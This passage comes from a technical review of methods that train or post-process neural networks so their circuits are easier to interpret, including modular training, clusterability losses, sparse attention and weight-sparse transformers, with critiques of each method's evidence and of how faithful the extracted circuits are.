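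The best results are on formulas. One network, trained to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, split into two parallel modules, each connected only to the inputs in its formula. Another, trained to compute √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), had a single active neuron in its third hidden layer, which closely tracked the quantity under the root.

These networks were small enough for Liu and colleagues to write out what they compute. Their activation function is σ(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and one module approximates the square as

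x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x)

for x between −1 and 1. This gives 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1, where the true value is 1. A person really can follow this computation, which is more than most penalties in this field have achieved. But Liu and colleagues knew the formulas in advance, and they judged mainly by eye that the full method gave clearer networks than L1 alone. Their diagrams draw each weight with a thickness proportional to its size, so small weights are invisible without being zero.

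The trained network needed only six hidden neurons to classify points from two interlocking crescents. Removing any one of the remaining weights caused it to misclassify some points.

The algorithmic tasks show that a clear diagram can still mislead. In one task, a network learned to add numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. It formed three separate modules, two that arranged the numbers in circles and one that arranged them in a bow tie. Earlier researchers had needed extra processing to find these patterns. When Liu and colleagues removed one module, accuracy fell from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The modules therefore depend on one another's contributions even though their wiring is separate, and studying one alone would not show how the network adds. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters whose majority corrects errors, but if three voters agree, losing one should do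 little harm.

In another task, the network learned to combine the 24 ways of reordering four objects, and nine of its input neurons stayed active. Mathematicians can represent these reorderings as 3 × 3 matrices, which have nine entries, and Liu and colleagues note that this matches the number of active neurons exactly. But they found no linear transformation that turned the matrices into the learned values. The best attempt over 100 random starts left an error of 56%, so the match does not show that the network learned this matrix representation.

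BIMT cost little accuracy on classification, but the loss on formulas rose more.

| Task | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate formulas (loss) | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Sums of shared squares (loss) | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Square root of a sum (loss) | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Addition modulo 59 (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The loss was roughly eight times as high in one of the three formula tasks and roughly eleven times as high in another. The losses are still small in absolute terms, and Liu and colleagues call the drop in performance modest.

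Liu and colleagues also applied BIMT to a two-layer transformer that had to infer a multiplier from one example. Pairs of neurons determined the multiplier nonlinearly, but no single neuron did, so someone inspecting neurons one at a time would miss it.

### Larger tests of BIMT

Liu and colleagues left language models to future work, and follow-up experiments seem to have stayed small. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested the method again on handwritten digits. He compared images of 8 and 3 to look for circuits that detect closed circles, and images of 4 and 9 to look for circuits that detect straight lines. For each pair, he copied activations from one image's run into the other's and kept the neurons that moved the output furthest towards the first image's output.

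The table shows the distance between the circuit's outputs and the full network's, with 95% intervals, and the share of connections missing from the circuit.

| Training | Circles: distance | Circles: missing | Lines: distance | Lines: missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 86.4% | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 95.5% | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.6% |
| L1 with length | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 98.2% | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 98.1% |
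| L1 with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 96.3% | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 95.8% |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 98.6% | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the plain L1 penalty. BIMT was clearly better than L1 on circles, but on lines the difference in distance was well within the error. The length term accounts for nearly all the connections missing beyond those missing under L1, and swaps add little. This fits a pruning test by Liu and colleagues, in which L1 with the length term did as well as full BIMT.

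The distances also depend on the scale of the outputs. A penalty that shrinks the weights may shrink the outputs too, which would reduce the distance between the circuit's output and the network's even if the circuit matched the network no better. The intervals come from resampling images with one network per method, so they don't include variation between training runs.

BIMT reduced the time needed to find a circuit by less than 2% compared with L1, while methods with swaps needed almost 1.5 times the memory during training. Nainani concludes that BIMT makes circuit discovery significantly more efficient. He also warns that modular training might leave only polysemantic neurons, but he did not test this. In larger networks, BIMT has produced fewer connections and may lead to neater diagrams, but it has not been shown to help a reader understand more.

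### Rewarding weights inside clusters

In BIMT, training determines where the modules form. A researcher can instead assign neurons to clusters and reward the network for keeping its weights inside them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) had already trained simple networks to be easier to divide into clusters, with little loss in accuracy, in the hope that this would make them easier to interpret.

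Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, reported that the hope was justified. The later paper from the project, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), no longer makes that claim. It defines the clusterability of a weight matrix as

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

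and trains the network to minimise

task loss − λC

A weight is inside a cluster if the input and output neurons it connects belong to the same cluster. If a matrix has two weights of 2 inside clusters and two weights of 1 between them, the squared weights sum to 8 inside clusters and 10 overall, so C is 0.8. If no weights connect different clusters, C is 1. With k equal clusters and random weights, C is about 1/k.

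An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 images scored only about 0.6 with two clusters, even when the team used an algorithm to look for a good division. Random weights would score 0.5. With the new loss, the 2024 network scored 0.99 with four clusters and performed about as well as before. It made little difference which neurons went into which cluster, so in later experiments the team assigned them arbitrarily and let training organise the weights around the division.

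| | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the measure | as they are, so opposite signs can cancel | squared |
| Networks | small image classifiers | also transformers for modular addition, GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma |
| Specialised clusters on CIFAR-10 | evidence that the method helps | also present in ordinary networks |
| Circuits in ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 | 61.25% larger on average | the same figure |
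| Conclusion | clusters are simpler and more interpretable | the expected interpretability benefits did not appear |

In both papers, the team switched off all clusters but one and measured accuracy on each class of image. Some clusters could recognise ships or trucks almost on their own. In the 2024 paper, the team presented this as a gain from modular training. The main change in the 2025 paper was that the team also ran the test on ordinary networks as a control, and found that groups of neurons in those networks specialised too. Golechha withdrew the 2024 paper in July 2025, but a withdrawal need not mean that the results were wrong, so the control is a better reason to discount the earlier claim.

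The language models gave no better support. Gemma's clusters did not specialise in different kinds of chemistry questions, and the modular version performed worse than the ordinary one. In GPT-2, the team switched on one cluster at a time in a layer. For about 80% of samples, no single cluster in the modular model was enough for a correct prediction. Where at least one cluster was enough, usually only one or two of the four worked in the modular model, while three or four often worked in the ordinary model. The modular clusters were therefore less interchangeable, but this does not show what any of them does.

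The remaining evidence for the method is that it produced smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues removed weights from the CIFAR-10 network as long as it could still recognise a given class, then counted the weights left. Averaged over the ten classes, the ordinary network's circuits had 61.25% more parameters than the penalised network's. On handwritten digits, they were between 8% and 68% larger. The 2025 paper argues that deleting connections between clusters does not directly explain the difference, because there are only 1,024 of them, or 0.37% of the network's 271,424 parameters.

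That comparison is too favourable to the method. The circuits plotted in the 2024 paper take up roughly 1% of the network or less, at most about 2,700 parameters, so 1,024 connections is a large number by comparison. The true number is probably higher, since a layer that connects 64 neurons to 64 others in four equal clusters has 3,072 connections between clusters. The penalty could therefore have caused much of the reduction just by removing these connections, without reorganising the rest.

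A layer can also be highly clusterable while its features are completely entangled. Suppose each neuron passes its value to one neuron in the next layer, and the two are always in the same cluster. Then C is 1, but a feature spread over all four clusters stays spread over all four. This may be why the team could make every component of a small transformer completely clusterable while it still solved modular addition.

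Rescaling can also raise C in a ReLU network. Suppose one neuron has an incoming weight of 1 from its own cluster and another of 1 from outside, and a second neuron has a single incoming weight of 1 from its own cluster. C is then 2/3. If the first neuron's incoming weights shrink to 0.1 and its outgoing weights grow tenfold, the output is unchanged but C rises to 0.99. A researcher could check for this by setting all the weights between clusters to zero and testing whether accuracy holds up.

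Even a real separation may not match the one a reader wants. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange and colleagues found little agreement between clusters based on how neurons respond to inputs and clusters based on how they affect outputs, so neurons grouped together by one measure can be split up by the other. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their clusters may have the wrong level of detail. So far, their loss has been shown to separate weights much better than it separates functions.

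### Closing attention links in a trained model

Attention links connect token positions and change with the text, whereas weights connect neurons in the same way on every input. An ordinary attention head gives every earlier position at least a little influence, so anyone tracing where information came from has to consider all of them.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, close most of these links in a model that is already trained. They add a gate to each link, which opens with probability

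p = 1/(1 + e^(−q·k))

where q·k is the match between one position's query and the other's key. A closed gate sets the link to exactly zero. If three links have matches of 2, 0 and −3, their gates open with probabilities 0.88, 0.50 and 0.05, so the expected number of open links is 1.43. Training minimises this number, summed over the whole model, on the condition that the prediction loss stays at or below a chosen target τ:

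minimise expected open links + λ × (prediction loss − τ)

Here λ multiplies the prediction loss, so raising it weakens the pressure towards sparsity. Training automatically lowers λ while the loss is below the target, which closes more links, and raises it when the loss goes above the target, which brings the loss back down. The researcher does not have to guess a penalty weight, and the sparse model ends with nearly the same loss as the original, which largely solves the problem of finding a loss-matched baseline.

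| Model | Parameters | Loss before | Loss after | Links kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The losses correspond to perplexity increases of about 2% and 5%. OLMo's scores on several standard tests stayed close to the original model's. Each training run took about 14 days, on one GPU for GPT-2 and eight for OLMo.

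The team then looked for the smallest set of attention heads that could preserve 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. To copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. Most of those nine attended to a single earlier position at a fixed distance, a pattern that researchers already associate with copying. Across four tasks, such as picking the right name or a later year, the sparse versions of the two models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

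Part of the drop in links follows directly from the penalty, because a closed link cannot belong to a circuit. The drop in heads is much smaller, but it is better evidence because the penalty isn't based on the number of heads.

Some evidence suggests that the sparse model is also easier to interpret. To trace how features affect one another in GPT-2, the team trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several later layers, and then examined which attention heads carried each effect. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the path from features about size to the answer "small" ran mainly through five heads in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. On average, an effect between two features passed through 3.4 times fewer heads. Computing these contributions for one prompt took minutes instead of hours.

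This is a practical gain for an analyst, and a 7-billion-parameter model lost little performance. But the feature analysis covers only GPT-2, and the team did not test whether people given the sparse circuits explained or predicted the model's behaviour any better.

The circuits above are each for a single prompt. But when Draye and colleagues ranked heads by their average importance over many prompts of the same kind, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original on the task of naming a later year. They suspect that the sparse model uses different circuits for different versions of the task. If so, the task as a whole became harder to explain even though each example became easier, because studying one prompt would teach a reader less about the next.

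The penalty also discourages open links without limiting what each one carries. Each link carries a whole vector, so a model could close nine of ten links and send a mixture of their contents through the tenth. The transcoder analysis could test for this by comparing how many unrelated features use each open link in the sparse model and in the original.

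## Training transformers with almost all weights at zero

Draye and colleagues removed attention links from trained models but left the weights dense, so every MLP neuron could still receive input from every channel (entry) of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues instead trained transformers from scratch with nearly all weights at exactly zero. They expected this to make the circuits for simple behaviours small enough for a person to follow completely.

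### A hard limit after every training step

Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of width 2,048. They were trained to predict Python code generated by GPT-4 models. The training data included 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens of code closer to the full variety of Python.

In each training step, AdamW, a standard algorithm for updating weights, first changes all the weights to reduce the prediction loss. The procedure then keeps the largest weights in each matrix, by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights, and the limit also applies to biases and token embeddings. Here is one step for a matrix that has four weights and may keep two.

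| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.90 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| After AdamW | 0.88 | −0.03 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| After the limit | 0.88 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Weight 3 was able to replace weight 2 because a weight of zero still has a gradient, which depends on the signal the connection would carry and on the error at the neuron it leads to. With TopK on activations, by contrast, a neuron outside the top K gets no gradient. But weight 4 starts from zero again at the next step, so it has to overtake a surviving weight in a single step. The team believes the method could explore different patterns of connections more efficiently.

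The limit on L0, the number of nonzero weights, is a constraint rather than a penalty, because the researcher sets it directly and the loss contains only the prediction error. A weight of 0.001 counts as much toward the limit as a weight of 1, so shrinking weights does not help the network meet it. The rescaling that can defeat an L1 penalty on activations therefore does not help either.

The team also tried penalising a smooth approximation of L0, which gradient descent can minimise. On a toy language task, this gave a slightly higher loss than the hard limit at every level of sparsity. A strong penalty often switched off all the model's weights and learning stopped, so the team had to prevent the penalty from reducing the number of active weights below a minimum.

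Training starts with a dense network. The allowed fraction of nonzero weights (L0) falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models, until as few as 1 in 1,000 weights are nonzero. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is multiplied by 1/√L0, so cutting L0 by a factor of 100 makes the updates ten times larger. Without this adjustment, lowering L0 gradually brought no benefit.

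The training procedure keeps at least four nonzero weights in every neuron and attention channel to prevent dead neurons. Gao and colleagues found that this rule raised the loss, and they suspect that it keeps some irrelevant neurons alive. They also added a dense table, with about 4.2 million entries, that scores every possible next token from the current token alone. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows which.

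### What the limit on activations adds

The models' activations are also mildly sparse. At each point where a component takes in, processes or sends out values, the model keeps the quarter with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. This rule does not apply to the residual stream itself. *Sparse Transformer* instead kept about 1 in 1,000 MLP neurons active and left the weights dense.

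The team varied this second limit while holding L0 and the total number of parameters fixed. A moderate limit improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but a very tight one made it worse. They conclude that weight sparsity lets a model keep more neurons active before its features become polysemantic. A plausible reason is that a neuron with few incoming connections has few features to mix, however often it is active.

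The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, because the test measured circuit size and not how many features each neuron responds to. But it suggests that the best number of active neurons, K, depends on the number of connections, so the best K for a dense model may not be the best for a sparse one.

### Finding a circuit with on–off masks

The team wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two continuations of some Python code. In one, the prompts differ only in whether a string opens with a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. In others, the correct choice depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string, or whether a file should be opened for reading or writing.

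A node in a circuit is one MLP neuron, one attention channel (an entry of a query, key or value), or one channel at the point where a component takes input from the residual stream or adds output to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit is one neuron with one input channel and one output channel, which makes three nodes and two edges.

For each task, the team searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it:

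1. Give each node a number τ between −1 and 1. A node with a positive τ stays in the circuit. Any other node has its activation fixed at its average over the training data. The choice applies to every prompt and every token position.
2. Run the masked model on 64 pairs of prompts and compute the task loss plus a small cost for every node that stays.
3. Adjust all the values of τ to lower this total. A switch that is either on or off has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it provides no useful gradient. The calculation substitutes the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve, which is known as a surrogate gradient.
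4. After this training, search for the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a task loss of 0.15.

A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer, since e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86. Guessing between two answers gives a loss of about 0.69.

The method requires a lot of tuning. The team ran the search with 256 settings for each combination of model and task, and results were generally poor at first. They also rescaled and shifted the pruned model's output scores before the final measurement, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. But the masks produced far smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their estimated contribution to the task.

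Fixing unused nodes at their averages is stricter than a common alternative, activation patching, which copies in activations from the other prompt of the pair. In the set-or-string task, both prompts of a pair use the same variable name, so copying activations between them leaves the name intact, and the search would miss the nodes that carry it. Replacing activations with their averages over the training data erases the name, so the circuit has to include those nodes. Activation patching gave better scores in early experiments, but the team found the circuits unsatisfying.

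### Smaller circuits at the same loss

The team compared a sparse model with a dense model that had a similar loss on the training data, which controls for overall capability. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges on average. The same search produced both sets of circuits, so a careless search of the dense model is unlikely to explain the difference.

Part of the reduction in edges follows directly from the sparsity constraint. In a dense model, a circuit of ten channels feeding ten neurons has 100 edges. In a model that keeps one weight in ten, the same 20 nodes would have about ten edges if the connections were random. The reader would have fewer connections to trace but just as many nodes to interpret. The search minimises nodes, while the reported measure counts edges, so comparing node counts as well would show how much simpler the computation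 itself became.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether the circuits were necessary by fixing each circuit's nodes at their average values and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks dropped severely, so the rest of the model could not take over, unlike in *Sparse Transformer*, where the model still predicted "mirror" without the circuit for that word. A replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirms the main results but disputes that the circuits reflect the model's true computation.

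The number of nonzero weights and the width of the model affect the results differently.

| Change | Loss on training data | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | higher | smaller |
| Wider model, same number of nonzero weights | lower | smaller |

The first change improves interpretability but reduces capability, and the second improves both. Widening the network can help even without adding connections. Suppose 40,000 nonzero weights connect 1,000 channels to 4,000 neurons, so each neuron has ten inputs on average. If the number of channels and neurons doubles but the number of nonzero weights stays the same, each neuron has five inputs on average. The matrix also has four times as many places where training could put a connection, so the larger network can represent everything the smaller one could and more.

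Longer training lowered the loss on the training data but generally made the circuits larger, so a sparse model that has trained for longer is not necessarily better to study.

### Closing a string with nine edges

Small circuits are useful only if a person can understand them. The team chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about one researcher-day on each. The clearest circuit closes a string with the matching quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 edges.

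The tokeniser treats an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it as a single token, so a string in a function call starts with either `("` or `('`. The circuit then works as follows:

1. The embedding of the opening token puts its identity into the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer turn this into two signals. The detector is positive for both kinds of opening quote. The classifier is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.
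3. An attention head in a much later layer uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is about the same at every position, so the last token attends strongly to the opening quote.
4. The head copies the classifier's value to the last token. A positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

The table shows an example with invented numbers for a four-token prompt. The query is 5, and each attention weight is the exponential of the query times the detector, divided by the sum of these exponentials.

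| | `print` | `("` | `hello` | `world` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Query × detector | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention from the last token | 0.007 | 0.980 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The last token receives 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, so the model predicts a double quote. If the string had opened with a single quote, the classifier would have been −1 and the last token would have received −0.98.

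The team checked the claim about the query by fixing it at one value across all the training data. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A constant query therefore keeps most of the loss reduction that the query provides, but perhaps not quite all of it outside this task.

The main components of this circuit (two neurons, one query–key channel and one value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign that a person could find such a circuit by following the weights alone, without first choosing a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) has since examined what individual weights mean.

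Some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning on ordinary code. In one that the team picked as a good example, the attention head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero outside strings. The nine edges do not explain the near-zero output outside strings, because nothing in the four steps signals that a string has ended. Some of the 32 other edges, or other parts of the model, probably provide that signal.

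### Counting brackets, and a failure the circuit predicts

A harder task asks the model to close a list of numbers with `]` if it is flat or `]]` if it is nested. The team's simplified circuit has three steps:

1. The embedding of each open bracket activates a detector.
2. A head in an early layer attends to all tokens about equally, so it writes the average of the detector to one residual channel. This average stands for nesting depth.
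3. A later head uses the depth as its query. If the depth is high enough, the head pushes the model towards `]]`. Otherwise, it attends to a built-in default called an attention sink, and the model predicts `]`.

The second step is the weak point because attention computes an average, not a sum. According to notes on a talk about the work by Gao, an attention sink can make the average behave more like a sum by acting like about 100 extra tokens. The head's output is then the number of open brackets divided by 100 plus the number of tokens. Suppose the model predicts `]]` when the output exceeds an invented threshold of 0.012.

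| Input | Open brackets | Tokens | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.009 | `]`, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.018 | `]]`, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 100 | 0.010 | `]`, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with an extra `[` | 2 | 15 | 0.017 | `]]`, wrong |

The circuit therefore implies that the model will make two mistakes, and the team confirmed both. A code comment with unmatched open brackets made the model close a flat list as if it were nested. Very long nested lists made it predict a single bracket, and these errors varied with the strength of the depth channel. The long lists caused this error in the complete model as well as in the pruned circuit.

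Predicting errors on new kinds of input is better evidence of understanding a circuit than scoring well on the prompts used to find it. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists, so the weakness is not specific to sparse models. The dense models may not have the same circuit, though, since any model that counts brackets by averaging over the text could make this mistake.

The simplified circuit also leaves out the 283 edges between its six channels and the rest of the model. The team removed another 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, with 1,217 more edges, because they seemed to repeat or amplify what the other parts did. They strengthened the depth signal by hand to make up for one of the removed layers. They tested this by replacing that layer's contribution to the depth channel with a linear function of the earlier layer's. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared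 with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution, so the two layers have mostly the same effect.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable named `current` holds a set or a string. When the code assigns `current = set()`, one head copies the variable's name to the position of `set()`. Later, another head attends to the position that carries this name and copies the type from there. The seven attention channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the model. The team doubts that anyone could easily trace this circuit or the bracket one without data from the task.

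### Information in the strength of an activation

In the bracket circuit, one channel represents several nesting depths through how active it is. Because one channel can carry more than a yes-or-no value, a network can meet a limit on connections without becoming fully interpretable. A complete explanation then has to cover why a node has a particular strength, not just when it is active.

To measure how much the strengths matter, Gao and colleagues allowed every node in a circuit only two values, such as 0 and 3, and measured the task loss again. Many circuits still worked. The results were noisy, but circuits from wider models with the same number of nonzero weights generally performed better under this restriction.

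Reducing the number of nonzero weights at a fixed total size tended to have the opposite effect, making circuits smaller but more dependent on exact strengths. This may be because a network with fewer connections puts more information into each activation. If so, the edge count overstates the gain in readability. A channel with three levels can still be easy to understand, as the bracket circuit shows, but one with dozens of meaningful levels probably would not be.

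### Cost and remaining limits

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute for training and use than dense models of similar capability. Modern graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 does this at about 989 trillion operations per second, but does other calculations at only about 60 trillion. A program that skips the zeros has to use the slower circuits, so it must avoid at least 94% of the multiplications to match the speed of a dense one. In practice, the team found that skipping zeros was faster only when fewer than about 1% of the weights were nonzero.

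Training is also inefficient because a zero weight may become nonzero again at any step, so the algorithm calculates gradients and keeps AdamW's running averages for every weight. The team thinks large savings are possible, but not enough to close the efficiency gap with dense models. Gao explains in a short summary that they mainly hope to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, from which researchers could learn how such systems work in general.

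The current method has not come close to that size. Gao and colleagues could not scale it beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and Barez and colleagues still describe scaling as a challenge. Counting zeros, the models that produced the circuits above have 118 million parameters for string closing and 475 million for the other two, according to *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the notes OpenAI released with the code.

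Even at this scale, some nodes are polysemantic. In the more complex tasks, several nodes often represent a concept together and also serve other functions, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A little superposition across small groups of nodes may be useful to a network, in which case widening the model would not remove it. Or the models may be too narrow, with thousands of channels where SAEs often have millions of features.

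Complex behaviour may also have no short description at this level of detail. A circuit for closing a quotation mark is small enough to draw by hand, but one for planning a program might have so many nodes that people would need automated tools to interpret it. The 20 tasks do not test how quickly circuits grow as behaviour becomes more complex.

### Bridges to an ordinary model

To reduce the compute that sparse training needs, OpenAI proposes training more efficiently or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one. They connected the two with bridges, small networks that translate between the models' residual streams before every attention and MLP layer.

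Each bridge has an encoder, which converts dense activations into sparse ones, and a decoder, which converts them back. The training loss has four parts:

- the sparse model's ordinary prediction loss;
- the error of each translation, compared with the other model's actual activations;
- the difference from the dense model's predictions when the computation starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one;
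- the same difference when it starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

The last two parts train the sparse model to match the dense one at each layer as well as in its final answers. With four attention layers and four MLP layers, the two versions can be mixed in 2⁸ = 256 ways. The team trained only on mixtures with a single switch between versions, which need far less computation.

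They tested the bridges with two four-layer sparse models and one four-layer dense model. In one test, they found a channel in a sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotes. They took the difference between the channel's activations on a single-quoted and a double-quoted prompt, translated this difference through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations on the double-quoted prompt. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote.

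In the other test, the channel tracked whether a line of code began with a word such as `if` or `while` and so had to end in a colon. Changing it made the dense model more likely to predict a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

With the bridges, the team did find directions in the dense model that influence the expected behaviour, but this does not mean that the dense model computes its answer with the sparse model's circuit. Many internal changes could make a model prefer a single quote, and the team picked both channels by hand. A stronger test would use the sparse circuit to predict how the dense model fails on unusual inputs, as was possible with the bracket circuit, and would cover many channels without selecting them first.

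Bridges also do not eliminate the compute needed to train a sparse model. To reduce it, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow range of text that matters for safety, such as examples of deception or refusal.

### Splitting trained weights into sparse factors

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They replace each weight matrix W of a finished model with the product of two sparse matrices:

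W ≈ AB

Replacing W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, creates a new row of units between them. Each unit uses a column of A to take a weighted sum of a few inputs, and a row of B to pass the result to a few outputs. A unit with ten inputs and ten outputs uses 20 numbers but affects 100 entries of W, so two sparse matrices can approximate a dense one.

The method looks for the A and B that minimise the average of

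‖hW − hAB‖²

over some recorded inputs h, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. It alternates between improving A while B stays fixed and improving B while A stays fixed, and keeps only the largest entries each time. The recorded inputs matter because the approximation can then be most accurate for signals that the model actually receives. A version that uses only the weights is also possible, but it harms predictions more when the factors are very sparse.

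In *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints*, replacing one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small took only 16,384 tokens and raised the loss by 0.0009 in the denser of two settings and 0.0083 in the sparser one. Transcoders and another trained method needed about a million tokens to get similarly close to the original model. The new units also gave circuits with fewer edges on all four tasks tested. Exact factorisations with dense factors needed more edges, so the advantage comes from the sparse connections and not from factorisation alone.

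Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small was harder, because small errors built up from layer to layer. The team then adjusted the nonzero values without adding connections, and compared the result with a model trained from scratch using a version of Gao and colleagues' method.

| Model | Tokens used | Nonzero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors, no adjustment | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
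| Factors, adjusted | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2,884 million | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

The adjusted factors matched the loss of sparse training with less than 1% as many tokens. Circuit sizes were similar on two of the four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuits found in the model trained from scratch had little effect or improved performance, while removing the circuits made of factor units harmed it.

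This comparison is less favourable to factorisation than it appears. The token count leaves out GPT-2's original training, which the model trained from scratch did not benefit from. That training should be counted when choosing how to build a readable model, though it can reasonably be left out if the goal is to understand GPT-2 itself. Both networks also keep about 32% as many nonzero weights as the dense version, compared with 0.1% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and the model trained from scratch had no limit on activations. The test therefore does not show how factorisation compares with sparse training under the conditions that gave the clearest circuits.

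At these densities, a single unit can still have many connections. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, the second MLP matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, or about 2.4 million entries. If the factors have half that many nonzero entries, divided among 768 units, each unit has an average of about 1,500 connections. Even a circuit with fewer edges than one made of transcoder features can be far too large to draw.

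Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the factors are not unique, so a different starting point or different recorded inputs can produce different units. They replaced all the matrices only in GPT-2 Small, and replaced just one in Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model they tested. They also examined six units from a circuit for choosing a later year. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, but a language model supplied these descriptions, and six units are too few to judge how readable the others are.

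Factorisation also leaves the original neurons unchanged. A unit that draws on 20 polysemantic neurons has few inputs, but a person still has to work out what each neuron means. Sparse training can change the neurons themselves, because they form while the limit on nonzero weights is in place.

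## Checking that an extracted circuit is the one the network uses

The search in the previous section looked for circuits with few nodes and a low task loss. A circuit can meet both goals without working the way the full network does. A network with n nodes has 2ⁿ possible circuits, and some may perform the task by a method that the full network never uses.

### How deleting nodes can create a solution

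Suppose three nodes influence whether a model continues a sentence with "she" or "he". After a female name, nodes A and B each add 2 to the score for "she" over "he", and node C subtracts 2. After a male name, the signs reverse. Each node averages zero, so deleting a node by setting it to zero has the same effect here as setting it to its average.

| Active nodes | Score for the right pronoun | Task loss |
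|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (the full model) | 2 | 0.13 |
| B | 2 | 0.13 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.69 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.69 |

Node B alone does as well as the full model, and deleting only B reduces the model to guessing, so B passes both the sufficiency and necessity tests that Gao and colleagues used. But A also passes both tests, and neither circuit includes C, which cancels half of what A and B contribute. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this "circuit non-uniqueness", meaning that different circuits, sometimes with little overlap, can each preserve a model's performance on a task.

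A search can even return a circuit for a task that the model cannot do. Without node A, B and C would cancel on every prompt and the full model would guess. The search could then delete C and keep B, which performs the task well by itself.

Deleting the right weights can make an untrained network classify images well. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), networks with random weights recognised 80% of handwritten digits after the researchers deleted some of the weights, compared with about 10% by chance. The researchers used a trained copy of the network to choose which weights to delete. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) searched for the deletions directly and matched the performance of a trained dense network. On the much harder ImageNet photos, a random ResNet-50 with some weights deleted did as well as a smaller trained network, ResNet-34, according to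 *Slot Machines* (2021).

The weights of these networks contained no solution, so the solution came from the choice of which weights to delete. Good performance after a search is therefore weak evidence about what the network did before it. These results do not show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong, because the searches could delete individual weights, which gave them far more freedom than a search over nodes.

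### Smaller circuits mostly replicated

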